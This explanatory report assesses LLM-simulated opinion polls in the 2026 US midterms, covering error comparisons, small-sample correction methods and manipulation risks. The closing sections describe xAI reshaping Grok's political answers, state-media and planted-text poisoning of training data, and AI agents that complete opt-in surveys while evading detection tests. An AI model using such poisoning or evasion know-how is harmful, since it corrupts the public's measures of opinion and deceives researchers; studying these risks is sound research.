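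Pollsters' accuracy varied widely. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared the final polls of five organisations in six close Senate races. The New York Times/Siena poll had an average error of 2.1 points, while Emerson's was 7.2 points in the four races it polled. As a root-mean-square error, the Times/Siena figure is 2.8 points, but this isn't directly comparable with Verasight's 8.3, because these polls took place in the last two weeks of the campaign and covered fewer races, and nobody knew beforehand which pollster would do best.

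Morris attributes most of the polls' error to their assumptions about turnout. In Morris's September and October polls with Verasight, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the expected national House result of about 14. Pollsters who relied more on whether people had voted before seem to have done worse. Morris has an interest in this explanation, since it means that Verasight's panel reached the right people.

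Nuttycombe and Foley's *Total Recall Bias* had pointed to another cause before the election. Many pollsters weight their samples so that the votes people remember casting in 2024 match the official result. If some disappointed Trump voters no longer admit to having voted for him, the pollster gives too much weight to the more loyal ones who do. Nuttycombe and Foley estimated that this made a typical national poll about 2 points too Republican.

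Simulated respondents avoid the memory problem if researchers assign their past votes from official returns. But a simulation still needs an assumption about who will vote. If Democrats have become more eager to vote since 2024, personas that reflect the 2024 electorate will be too Republican unless researchers adjust for turnout.

### Did later vote counts change the comparison?

Verasight scored the forecasts against the New York Times count of 5 November, two days after the election, and its published figures still use that count. Later counts could change both errors but probably wouldn't change the difference between them much. If every margin moved 1 point towards the Democrats, the simulation's error would be 9.0 points and the polls' 7.0. If every margin moved 1 point the other way, the errors would be 7.6 and 5.9.

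The number of correct winners is more sensitive to late changes. Mississippi had no declared winner until 11 November, when the Democrat Scott Colom led by 4,669 votes out of 962,237, according to Stevenson (2026), in *How polls, forecasts got Mississippi Senate race so wrong*. Every legitimate public poll had favoured the Republican. If a late change like this reversed the result in one of Verasight's 14 races, the polls would keep their one-race lead as long as both methods had picked the same candidate there. If the methods had picked different candidates, either the simulation would move ahead by 10 to 9 or the polls' lead would grow to 11 to 8.

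### How much 14 races can show

Polling errors tend to go in the same direction across states. For polls taken 18 days before an election, Morris (2026), in *The Senate is one ordinary polling miss from a blowout*, puts the typical national miss at 3.7 points, with further errors in individual states. Fourteen races in one year therefore contain less information than 14 separate tests. If *r* is the correlation between errors in different races, the equivalent number of independent races for estimating a method's usual lean is

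14 / (1 + 13*r*)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.9. A method that was 5.7 points too Republican in 2026 could easily be too Democratic in 2028.

The comparison with polls is somewhat more robust, because both methods were tested against the same national result. If Republicans had done better by the same amount in every race, the polls would still have had the lower root-mean-square error for shifts of up to about 7 points. Beyond that, the simulation would have had the lower error because it leaned Republican. But its larger scatter, 6.0 points compared with 5.1, could easily be due to chance in so few races. The test is good evidence that this simulation didn't beat the polls in 2026, but much weaker evidence that it would usually do worse than them.

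The simulation also benefited from human polling. Pew's surveys supplied the party balance of the personas, and GPT-6 Sol may have learned from early polls of the races or of Trump's approval. This could be one reason the simulation and the polls erred in the same direction. Another possible reason is a change in opinion during the last five weeks, which neither could have measured.

Verasight had little incentive to build the best possible competitor to its own surveys. It froze its forecasts and documented its method publicly, which reduces this concern, but a vendor of synthetic polls might still have built something better. Verasight calls elections arguably a best case for the method. They do get heavy news coverage, and most people vote along party lines, but forecasters also have to predict turnout, which is unnecessary for a poll on tariffs or zoning.

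### What past results alone would have predicted

The comparison doesn't include a simple forecast from past results, which would show how much GPT-6 Sol added to the population table. Repeating each state's last result would have been a poor forecast. In Texas, it would have missed by about 26 points, because Trump won the state by about 14 points in 2024 and the Democrat James Talarico won its Senate race by 12. A fairer baseline would include the usual midterm swing against the president's party.

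*ElectIt*, by Ebanks, Katz and King, forecasts every House and Senate race in 2026. One version uses past results, incumbency and the midterm penalty, but no polls. The researchers planned to evaluate it after all races were decided, so it has no score yet to compare with Verasight's.

Morris's work on population tables gives a rough idea of how accurate estimates can be without a language model. A statistical model that combined such a table with survey data had a root-mean-square error on vote share of 2.0 points for the 2024 Senate races and 3.8 points for the 2022 races, or 4.0 and 7.6 points on the margin. These figures cover safe seats as well as competitive ones, and Morris chose some of the model's settings after comparing alternatives on the 2024 results. The figures are therefore not fairly comparable with those for a forecast fixed before the vote.

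### A House forecast that erred the other way

*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, *PS: Political Science & Politics*, 2026) reports a simulation of the 2026 House elections that overestimated the Democrats.

Jonaitis and colleagues based the simulation on research into how people answer survey questions. Each persona had an invented biography and memories of important events, and some also received news. The model then worked through questions on turnout and candidate choice in stages. They combined the answers from a single week using regression with poststratification, the method described earlier for estimating opinion in small areas.

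The simulation put Democrats ahead by 18.7 points nationally, while the polling average had them ahead by 8.7. Democrats were on course to win by about 14, so the simulation was slightly closer on this one number, overestimating their lead by 4.7 points while the polling average underestimated it by 5.3.

This may well be luck. Jonaitis and colleagues describe leftward bias as a persistent problem for the method, and in 2026 polls happened to underestimate Democrats, so such a bias would have moved the simulation closer to the results. In an election where polls overestimated Democrats, the same bias would have made the simulation much worse than the polls. Jonaitis and colleagues also caution that their comparisons don't establish how well the method predicts.

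Adding biographies, memories and news to the personas' demographic traits moved the estimate towards the Democrats. Personas that received news produced a larger Democratic lead than those without it, though the difference was very uncertain. Verasight's simulation of the same electorate, for a different office, leaned 5.7 points towards the Republicans. The direction of the bias seems to depend on how the researchers built the simulation, so a buyer can't correct a synthetic poll by subtracting a standard bias.

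### Asking models directly during the 2024 campaign

Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) tested models without personas in *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*. They used answers collected almost daily during the 2024 presidential campaign, in which models predicted how voters would respond to exit-poll questions, including whether they viewed each candidate favourably. Because the models answered before the election, they could not have memorised the exit polls.

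All nine model versions with usable answers overestimated Harris's favourability on average over the campaign. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo predicted well over 80%. Single answers could be much lower, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's prediction of 42% on 23 September. Errors for Trump were smaller, at 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll used for comparison. Internet access didn't consistently help, even though it let models look up current polls.

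Although the questions were about exit polls, Parikh and colleagues compared the predictions with five pre-election polls from July to October 2024. Three of the five surveyed all adults, while exit polls cover only voters. That difference is unlikely to explain an error of 10 points or more for Harris. Some models refused to make predictions, so the results cover only the models that answered.

Chatbots with access to polls did better in an informal test before the 2026 midterms. For an October blog post, *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots to consult polls, betting markets and Wheeler's forecasting model. All ten correctly predicted that Democrats would win the Senate. Without the polls, six of the ten predicted that Republicans would keep it.

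## Correcting simulated answers with a small human sample

Simulations can lean either way, so a researcher who wants to correct one has to measure its bias on each question by asking a few real people the same thing. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues tested how well this works in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2026). All of the researchers, including Gligorić, work at universities.

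### How the correction works

The researcher needs the traits of everyone in a large group, and answers from a small random sample of it. The model simulates an answer for everybody, including the people in the sample. The estimate is

average simulated answer in the whole group + average of (human − simulated answer) in the sample

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, and the model estimates that 58% of them support apartment buildings. The town polls 200 randomly chosen residents, and 45% say yes. The model predicted 57% for these same 200 people, which was 12 points too high. The corrected estimate for the town is 58 − 12 = 46%.

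Statisticians call this step *rectification* and the general method *prediction-powered inference*. It removes the model's bias because a random sample resembles the whole group on average. Write *Y* for a person's real answer and *S* for the simulated one. If the town repeated the survey many times, the estimates would average

mean of *S* + (mean of *Y* − mean of *S*) = mean of *Y*

The simulated answers cancel out, so a model that overstates everyone's support by 40 points adds no more error to the corrected estimate than one that overstates it by 4.

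The argument fails if the model's errors for the sampled people differ systematically from its errors for everyone else. A model trained on the 200 residents' answers will predict those residents unusually well, so the correction will be too small. The researcher therefore can't use the same answers for both training and correction.

### How much precision the simulation adds

A plain average of the 200 human answers has no bias either, so the simulation is worth including only if it makes the estimate more precise. In the example, the simulation moved the estimate from 45% to 46% because, judging by the model's predictions, the sample contained slightly too few supporters. This adjustment helps only if the model can distinguish supporters from opponents.

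Researchers therefore multiply the simulated answers by a weight λ between 0 and 1, where 0 means ignoring them. With *n* human answers and practically unlimited simulated ones, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(*Y*) + λ²Var(*S*) − 2λCov(*Y*, *S*)] / *n*

This is smallest when λ = Cov(*Y*, *S*)/Var(*S*). It then equals Var(*Y*)(1 − ρ²)/*n*, where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and the simulated ones, as Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026) show in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*. Without the simulation the variance is Var(*Y*)/*n*, so the *n* human answers have become as informative as

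*n* / (1 − ρ²)

This is the *effective sample size*. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes how researchers can use it before fieldwork to choose a mix of human and simulated answers that fits their budget.

The table applies the formula to 200 human answers.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective sample size | Where researchers found it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 208 | Digital twins built from 500 answers (Peng and colleagues) |
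| 0.26 | 215 | GPT-5-mini on European attitudes |
| 0.28 | 217 | Gemini 2.5 Flash on European attitudes |
| 0.50 | 267 | |
| 0.90 | 1,053 | |

The benefit stays small until the correlation between simulated and human answers is high, because it depends on the square of that correlation. Doubling the value of the human answers requires a correlation of 0.71. GPT-3 exceeded that level in predicting 2020 votes, where its agreement beyond chance was 0.77, but it had been given each person's party and ideology.

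For many questions, no model's predictions can reach a correlation of 0.9 with people's answers. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, note that people repeat their own answers only about 80% of the time. On an evenly split yes/no question with that much inconsistency, a model that knew every person's exact chance of saying yes would reach a correlation of 0.77. Combining its predictions with 200 human answers would give an estimate as precise as one from 500 human answers alone.

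The correlation has to be calculated across individuals. Sanders, Ulinich and Schneier (2023), in *Demonstrations of the Potential of AI-based Political Issue Polling*, reported that ChatGPT's results, when broken down by ideology, typically had a correlation above 0.85 with human results. Putting 0.85 into the formula would give an effective sample size of 721, but knowing how liberals and conservatives differ on average does little to predict which liberals disagree with the rest.

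Simulated answers can be highly accurate and still add nothing to a human sample if they are all identical. GPT-4o's 94% match on Chileans' trust in political parties almost certainly came from giving every persona the same answer.

### What 100 human answers achieved

Krsteski and colleagues used a federal nutrition survey from 2015–16, in which about 8,500 people listed what they had eaten in a day, and two questions from Pew's panel, on whether people live better than their parents did at the same age (691 people) and how well Supreme Court justices keep their politics out of their decisions (643 people). For each question, the researchers drew 100 people at random, hid everyone else's answers and tried to estimate the average for the whole group. The data is public, so the models may have trained on it, and any memorised answers would have made the method look better.

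GPT-4o mini and three small open models simulated the answers. The researchers prompted the models with people's traits or with personas written from their earlier answers, or trained the models on past survey data. Without correction, the simulations missed the true average by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. Correction with a tuned weight reduced the average miss to between 2.8% and 5.4%. The paper's claim that about 100 human answers bring the bias within 5% is based on these averages, and single results were off by as much as 7.7%. For the diet question, where the true average was 1,766 kilocalories, 5% is 88 kilocalories.

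The accuracy of the corrected estimates came mostly from the 100 people interviewed. The tuned weights on the simulated answers averaged 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the corrected estimates were close to plain averages of the human answers. Adding the simulation raised the effective sample size by 1% to 14% over those averages, which implies correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.35 between simulated and human answers. In the best case, 100 interviews with the simulation were as precise as 114 without it. That saves under $70 at the price Morris and colleagues gave for Verasight's panel, which was less than five dollars an interview.

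Giving the simulated answers full weight was worse than ignoring them. With full weight, 100 human answers gave an estimate only as precise, on average, as 57 to 68 human answers would give alone. This loss occurs whenever Cov(*Y*, *S*) is less than half of Var(*S*), because the simulated answers then add more noise than they remove.

On the Supreme Court question, party identification alone would have worked better than any of the models. Its correlation with people's answers was 0.51. By the same formula, adjusted for the limited number of people in the test, using party in place of simulated answers would have made 100 interviews worth about 128. The best model reached 107, even though its prompt included party. Pollsters who weight by party already get much of this benefit, so a simulation helps them only if it adds information that their weights don't include.

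Ye and Yoganarasimhan, at the University of Washington, tested many more questions and also found small gains. They used GPT-4o on 68 questions from the Twin-2K-500 data and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 133 questions from the 2024 Cooperative Election Study. The tuned correction reduced the mean squared error by 3.6% in the first set and 1.5% in the second. The best weight was zero for 26 of the 68 questions and 40 of the 133.

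Ye and Yoganarasimhan gained more by changing how many people answered each question. A statistical model trained on other questions predicted how much variance the correction would leave, and they assigned respondents in proportion to the square root of that variance. A question with four times the predicted variance got twice as many people. This brought the total reduction in squared error to 11.4% and 10.5%. Some of that improvement may not need a language model, because statisticians have known since the 1930s that a survey should collect more answers where answers vary most.

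### Training the model or correcting it

Researchers can also use human answers to train the model. With 1,000 answers to the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest bias by using 20% for training and the rest for correction. Using a larger share for training raised the precision gain only from about 0.3% to 1.2%, while the bias rose from 1.2% to 3.0%. They advise keeping 60% to 80% for correction, but warn that the best split will vary with the data.

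The formula supports a stricter rule. If a share *s* of the answers goes into training, only (1 − *s*)*n* remain for the correction. The result beats a plain average of all *n* answers only if

(1 − *s*)*n* / (1 − ρ²) > *n*, which means ρ² > *s*

Training on 20% of the answers is therefore worthwhile only if the trained model reaches a correlation above 0.45, and none of the gains in the paper imply a correlation that high. A researcher who wants a single number is better off putting all the new answers into the estimate. Training makes more sense with answers left over from earlier surveys. Krsteski and colleagues also recommend it when the researcher wants a model for follow-up questions, but the model's answers to those questions then go uncorrected.

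Jiang and Liu query the language model several times per question and train a second, smaller model to predict the human answer from the simulated ones. This reduced the raw simulation's error in estimating average opinion by up to 58%. The method can predict answers to questions that no human has answered, but it lacks the guarantee that comes with asking a random sample of people the question itself.

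### Groups and individuals

A correction calculated for the whole population can make the estimate for one group worse. Suppose a model overstates support by 14 points among men and by 4 among women, each half of the town. The overall correction subtracts 9 points, which leaves the estimate 5 points too high for men and 5 points too low for women. Krsteski and colleagues got a similar result when they applied one correction to everybody in the diet survey. The error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, while the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. The error also fell for five other groups.

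Correcting each group separately requires a random sample from each group. If a group makes up 13% of the population, a random sample of 100 people will include about 13 of its members, and a correction based on 13 people is too imprecise to be much use.

Rectification changes only the total, so individual answers stay wrong. Before correction, the simulated calorie counts were off by an average of 815 to 1,418 kilocalories per person. Rectification therefore doesn't help a campaign that wants to know which people to contact.

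### How many people is a simulation worth?

Sometimes a researcher has no human answers to the new question but has plenty to earlier ones. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) use the earlier questions to decide how many simulated answers to count. They describe the method in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, the expanded version of their paper on generating too many. The researcher simulates answers to each earlier question and checks whether a confidence interval based on *k* of them contains the human result. The researcher then chooses the largest *k* at which the intervals still rarely miss the human result, and bases the new question's interval on that many simulated answers.

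In one illustration, true support is 40% and the model's answers average 60%. With six or fewer simulated answers, the interval is too wide to be useful, and with about 18 or more, it excludes the true 40%.

Under certain assumptions, the chosen number also estimates how many real people's answers would be as informative as the model's. Huang and colleagues compare the model to a call centre where the same few people answer every call, so calling a thousand times reveals what the staff think but nothing about anyone else. On 385 opinion questions from Pew's panel, GPT-4o was equivalent to about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of 13 percentage points. On mathematics questions for schoolchildren, every model was equivalent to about 20 people or fewer. The method's guarantee holds on average over questions similar to the earlier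 ones, so it offers little protection on a question about an unprecedented event.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, by academics in Switzerland and South Korea, measures the accuracy of current models by the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate. Sixteen models estimated the percentage of people choosing each answer, mostly without personas. On 961 older questions, they were as accurate as random samples of 6 to 23 people, with Claude Fable 5.2 at the top. On 250 questions from polls held in October and early November 2026, after every model had been trained, the range was 7 to 49 people. Most of these later polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better.

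Memorisation probably inflated some of the older results. Claude Fable 5.2's answers were as informative as those of 345 people on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, a widely cited American study, but only as informative as those of 13 to 79 people on the other six survey programmes.

The paper also describes a simple way to combine a simulation with a survey by counting the simulation as *r* extra respondents, where *r* is its worth. If the model in the town example is worth 50 people, the estimate is (200 × 45 + 50 × 58)/250, or 47.6%. Averaged over many questions, this is as accurate as a survey of *n* + *r* people. But unlike rectification, it leaves part of the model's bias in the estimate. It can make the estimate for any single question less accurate, and a tenth of the older questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. The benefit also shrinks as the survey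 grows, since 50 extra people add 25% to a sample of 200 but only 5% to a sample of 1,000.

Combining models hardly helped, because they made the same mistakes. All sixteen together were worth 25 people on the older questions, compared with 23 for the best one alone. Adding real poll results to the prompt helped much more. On questions from a weekly American poll, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 people on its own and 50 when its prompt included the results for half of the poll's other questions. For groups such as young adults or Republicans, it was worth 27 members of the group on its own and 163 when the prompt included the overall result for the same question.

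Old polls were even better. For 44 questions that the pollster repeated within five weeks, the previous result was as informative as polling 286 people, while the simulations were as informative as polling 18 to 86. Combining a simulation with the previous result added at most 1%.

The "equivalent sample size" in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) is the number of human answers a conventional algorithm must be trained on to predict as well as the language model, so it is not comparable with any of these figures.

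### Reading real people's posts instead

A language model can help estimate opinion without simulating anyone. Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, proposed having a model read what real people post on social media. They collected tweets before the 2020 presidential election from accounts that had posted about the candidates. An OpenAI model then read each account's posts and recorded the user's likely age, sex, education, voting intention and other traits. The output resembles a survey file in which each row describes a real person. They then used regression with poststratification, with a population table of 117,844 types of people, to estimate the vote in each state.

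The journal version, *Artificially intelligent opinion polling* (2026), reports that the model's labels tended to agree with those of human raters, and that the state estimates were about as accurate as FiveThirtyEight's polling averages. The researchers published after the election, so they could have adjusted the method to fit the result. The method needs to be tested on a future vote.

This approach avoids the main specification error of a synthetic poll, because when people change their minds, their posts change too. The model can still misread a joke or get someone's age wrong, which adds measurement error.

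The harder problem is that one candidate's supporters may be more likely to post than the other's. Suppose a state has equal numbers of Trump and Biden supporters with identical traits, and 10% of the Trump supporters post about the election but only 5% of the Biden supporters do. The posts then favour Trump two to one, and weighting can't fix this because the two groups have the same traits. Cerina and Duch add a term to the regression to correct for this selection. Researchers can't tell from the posts alone how large the correction should be, because the posts don't include the views of people who stay silent.

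### What no correction repairs

Human samples have the same weakness when people refuse to take part. Krsteski and colleagues treat the human answers as the truth and assume a simple random sample, but acknowledge that real surveys suffer from nonresponse and selection bias. Even Pew's August survey had a combined response rate of about 3%.

Suppose 50% of the people who respond support the apartment buildings, but only 44% of all residents do. The people who refuse have the same age, party and other traits as those who respond, so the model predicts 58% support in both groups. The correction is 50 − 58 = −8, and the estimate is 58 − 8 = 50%. Rectification removes the model's error but leaves all 6 points of nonresponse error. If refusal had depended on party, the simulation could have helped, because it covers people of every party in the right proportions. Ordinary weighting would have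 helped too.

Coverage error remains for the same reason. A researcher can write personas for residents without a phone or an internet connection, but if the survey can't reach them, nobody can measure how wrong the model is about them. The correction assumes that the model errs by as much for them as for everyone else.

Nonresponse also affects estimates of how many human respondents a simulation is worth. These estimates compare the simulation with a random sample in which everyone answers, a standard that real polls also fail to meet. On an evenly split question, a poll of 1,000 people with a 3-point bias is only about as accurate as such a sample of 217. The comparison also treated published polls as the truth, so a model that reproduced their bias would have scored better.

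A better model can make a biased sample more misleading. With 200 human answers alone, the town would report 50% with a margin of error of 6.9 points, a range that includes the true 44%. Adding a simulation that has a correlation of 0.9 with the human answers shrinks the margin to 3 points, and the range no longer includes the true figure.

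## Manipulation of synthetic and human polls

The errors covered so far can arise even when everyone wants an accurate result, but some people want a particular result. A sponsor can run a simulation many times and publish the most favourable answer, or present simulated answers as those of real people. A developer or propagandist can influence what a model learns. AI agents, which are programs that use a web browser on their own, can fill in polls meant for people. Researchers and journalists have documented parts of each method, but they have rarely documented anyone using one to distort a poll on purpose.

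### Publishing the most favourable run

Cummins showed how widely results vary with the model, prompt and settings, so a sponsor who tries enough combinations will probably find a convenient one. Suppose a simulation puts support for a new tax at 48% on average over all reasonable configurations, and single runs vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the sponsor makes 66 independent runs, as many as the configurations Cummins tried on the 2016 election data, the highest will on average be

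2.35 × 4 = 9.4 points

above the average. The sponsor can then report 57% support and describe the method of that run truthfully. Real configurations often resemble each other, which limits the gain. If the 66 runs varied only as much as 10 independent ones, the best would be about 6 points above the average.

A sponsor can also commission several human polls and publish only the most favorable, but this shifts the result less and costs more than doing the same with synthetic polls. If each poll has 1,000 respondents and opinion is evenly split, results vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so the most favorable of 66 polls would be less than 4 points above the average. The 66 polls would cost about $300,000 at Verasight's prices. Lam and colleagues paid about 15 cents per simulated respondent for a whole questionnaire, and at that rate 66 synthetic polls of 1,000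 respondents would cost about $10,000.

No sponsor is known to have done this with a synthetic poll, but it would be hard to detect because discarded runs leave no public trace.

### Loaded questions and push polls

Sponsors can influence a human poll through its wording. Asking whether people support a "job-killing" tax pushes them towards opposing it, but readers can notice this if the pollster publishes the question. In a simulated poll, the published question can be neutral while the slant is in the personas the model is told to adopt. A sponsor could describe every simulated respondent as worried about household bills before asking about the tax.

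*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tests how models react to political signals of this kind by adding contested terms, a slanted premise or information about the user to questions from national election surveys. The paper cautions that a changed answer may only mean that the model went along with the premise, not that its political position moved. A sponsor who only wants a different percentage could use either effect.

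A push poll is a campaign message disguised as a survey. Callers try to influence large numbers of voters by asking whether they would still support a candidate if they knew about some alleged scandal, and may not record the answers. Simulated respondents don't vote, so there is no use in trying to influence them this way, and a synthetic poll can mislead only the people who see its results.

### Developers and planted text

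The clearest evidence of a developer changing a model's political answers concerns Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The public radio station WUSF (2025) reports that when a user asked Grok in 2025 to name the greatest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk objected and promised to fix the answer by morning, and it changed to "low fertility rates".

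The New York Times then tested Grok on 41 political questions from the survey organisation NORC. It recreated earlier versions of the chatbot by applying the general instructions xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially on government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the Times passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). xAI could therefore change the answers but had only partial control over their direction.

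Grok gave these answers without being assigned a persona. Researchers who connect to a model directly also write their own instructions, so changes to a public chatbot's instructions may not carry over to a synthetic poll, but changes to the model's training would.

Governments can influence training through the media they control. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1.6% of the Chinese-language documents in a large open training collection matched text that the Chinese state had written or coordinated. Among documents about political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. The researchers then trained an older open model, Llama 2, on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, its Chinese-language answers about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80%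 of comparisons, compared with about 50% if the training had no effect.

Commercial models show a similar pattern. In 75% of comparisons, human raters found the answer in Chinese more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than the answer in English. Across 37 countries, models tended to favour the government more in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and some of the authors have financial interests in AI companies. None of the six studies simulated survey respondents, but a synthetic poll on trust in the Chinese government could well come out too high for the same reason. It might still match a human poll if people in China hesitate to criticise the government to an interviewer.

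State media write mainly for human readers, but some companies now write for models. They publish large numbers of online product rankings that favour their own goods, expecting chatbots to repeat them, according to Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026). *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studies planted text in controlled experiments that train models on material favouring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. These experiments test brand preference, which differs considerably from a persona's opinion on taxes.

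Planted text could have a faster effect on a system that reads current news. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) examines this risk with 210 controversial questions, adding two to seven one-sided documents per topic to a collection of about 52,000. The company Aaru gives its simulated respondents news that such people would probably read, according to the forecasting newsletter Silver Bulletin. In Verasight's THESEUS test, when a news summary included an estimate of national opinion, simulated Democrats and Republicans both moved towards it. A false poll result planted in the news could have the same effect, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

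### Simulated results reported as polls

Simulated answers have already appeared in the press as the views of real people. In March 2026 the Arkansas nonprofit Heartland Forward published a poll in which Aaru, a company that sells simulations, had generated all the answers. The *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) reported that 88% of "Americans" considered maternal mortality a serious problem, and explained only in a closing note that Aaru had simulated thousands of individuals. The press release, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health* (2026), called the results "new national research".

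On the same day, Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) reported Aaru's finding that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. According to Weatherby and Recht's *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, the story did not originally mention that the finding came from a simulation. Axios later added that Aaru is "an AI simulation research firm". Twelve days after the first story, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) presented the 88% figure as the nonprofit's finding about Americans, again without mentioning the simulation.

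Heartland Forward reported that 52.6% trusted physicians and 52.1% trusted nurses, so an error of 3 points could erase both majorities. It also reported that nearly 60% of "respondents" said they or someone close to them had experienced complications in pregnancy or childbirth, but simulated respondents have no such experiences. When Verasight used GPT-5.2 to simulate answers about inadequate medical care, another personal experience, the results were off by an average of 30 points. Aaru's system may be better, but its record is mixed. The day before the 2024 election, its model had Kamala Harris ahead in Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, all of which Trump won.

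These events document misleading presentation, not an intention to deceive, since Heartland Forward did include the note.

Mixing real and simulated respondents is harder to notice. Silver Bulletin reports that around the same time, a pollster called the Public Sentiment Institute added 114 AI agents to 373 real people, so agents made up 23% of the combined sample. If 45% of the people and 60% of the agents supported a policy, the published figure would be 48.5%. The usual formula would also give a smaller margin of error, 4.4 points instead of 5.1, even though the pollster had not interviewed any more people.

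FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) explains why the website excludes both kinds from its polling averages. Averaging works because pollsters make partly different mistakes, but simulations tend to make the same ones. If simulations learn from polls and polls include simulated respondents, an error can pass between them without new information from the public to correct it.

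Someone can publish a false poll without running a simulation. In August 2026 an unknown firm called Median Strategies admitted inventing results for two races and called it a "short-term social experiment", according to Axios. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor, its fake poll had Francesca Hong ahead of David Crowley by 23 points, but Crowley won by half a point. Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass's campaign shared the other fake poll on social media and later deleted the post. The New York Times, RealClearPolitics and FiftyPlusOne had left Median's polls out of their databases, according to PBS's *What to know about the fake election poll numbers*.

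### AI agents in opt-in polls

Polls of real people can also be manipulated. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Dartmouth College political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completed online surveys in a test environment and passed nearly all the standard quality checks. Westwood then calculated that between 10 and 52 false answers per poll would have put the other candidate ahead in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents per answer.

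The numbers are small because the race was close. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average, and a 1-point lead among 1,600 people is a lead of 16 people. If someone adds *k* false answers for the trailing candidate to a poll of *n* people with a lead of *L*, the new lead is

(*nL* − *k*) / (*n* + *k*)

With a 1-point lead, 17 false answers reverse the order. With a 10-point lead, it takes 161.

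Westwood also calculated that 55 to 97 false answers would put the other candidate ahead by more than the margin of error. The calculation appears to use the margin for one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates is about twice as large, so by that standard it would take about 100 false answers, instead of 57, in the poll with the 1-point lead.

Polling averages offer limited protection against false answers. Westwood simulated ten polls of 1,500 people and added just under 30 false answers to each of five polls. This changed the lead in those five by about 2 points and the average lead across all ten by about 1, enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie.

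These calculations show how false answers would affect a poll, but not whether anyone could get them into one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than staying undetected in a managed panel, where the panel company tracks each account over time. The journal that had published Westwood's study rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for the survey platform Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise it. The objection is still fair because Westwood didn't test whether agents could last in a real panel.

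Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents in real panels. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, they ran the same survey on seven platforms, with 76 to 205 respondents on each. The share who failed at least one of five AI detection tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service using Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Among people tested in person, it was 2.4%. Some of the online failures may have come from people who pasted text or looked up answers.

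Verasight's panel had a failure rate of 8.6%, or 9 of 105 respondents. Some tests of synthetic polls used Verasight's interviews as the human benchmark. If 6% of the answers in such a benchmark came from agents, and those answers differed from people's by 20 points, the benchmark would be off by 1.2 points. An error that size is too small to explain the large errors on zoning or health care, but it is more than half of THESEUS's error on presidential approval.

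A study funded by Prolific found much less contamination. It flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. Most of the flagged answers were so poor that they probably came from older, simpler bots. The study used only participants with good records, which may partly explain why it found less. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and hasn't let outsiders examine its detection tool.

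The known motive for having agents answer surveys is money. *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* (Tchernichovski and Jacoby, 2026), a commentary on the study by Zhang and colleagues, describes the people behind the agents as survey participants who let an agent do the work to earn a few dollars. One agent, built by someone who knew Zhang and colleagues' tests in detail, evaded them every time, but it cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned $1. That would deter someone who wants the payment, but not necessarily a campaign or a foreign government. No study described here found a political actor using agents to change a poll.

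### Bogus respondents and probability panels

Opt-in polls contained false answers before AI agents arrived. In November 2024, Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 people from opt-in sources. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that 18% made at least one of four claims that were almost certainly untrue. One in ten said they had visited the International Space Station. AI probably wrote only about 1% of the answers to an open question, though Mercer notes that subtler AI-written answers may have gone undetected.

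Removing the suspicious respondents improved most measures of quality but made the poll overstate support for Democrats slightly more. Bogus respondents tended to say they had voted for the winner, Donald Trump, which had partly offset this bias. They also often claimed to be young or Hispanic. Pew's Michael Dimock warned before the midterms that fake respondents particularly affect estimates for these two groups, whose votes could be decisive (*The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*).

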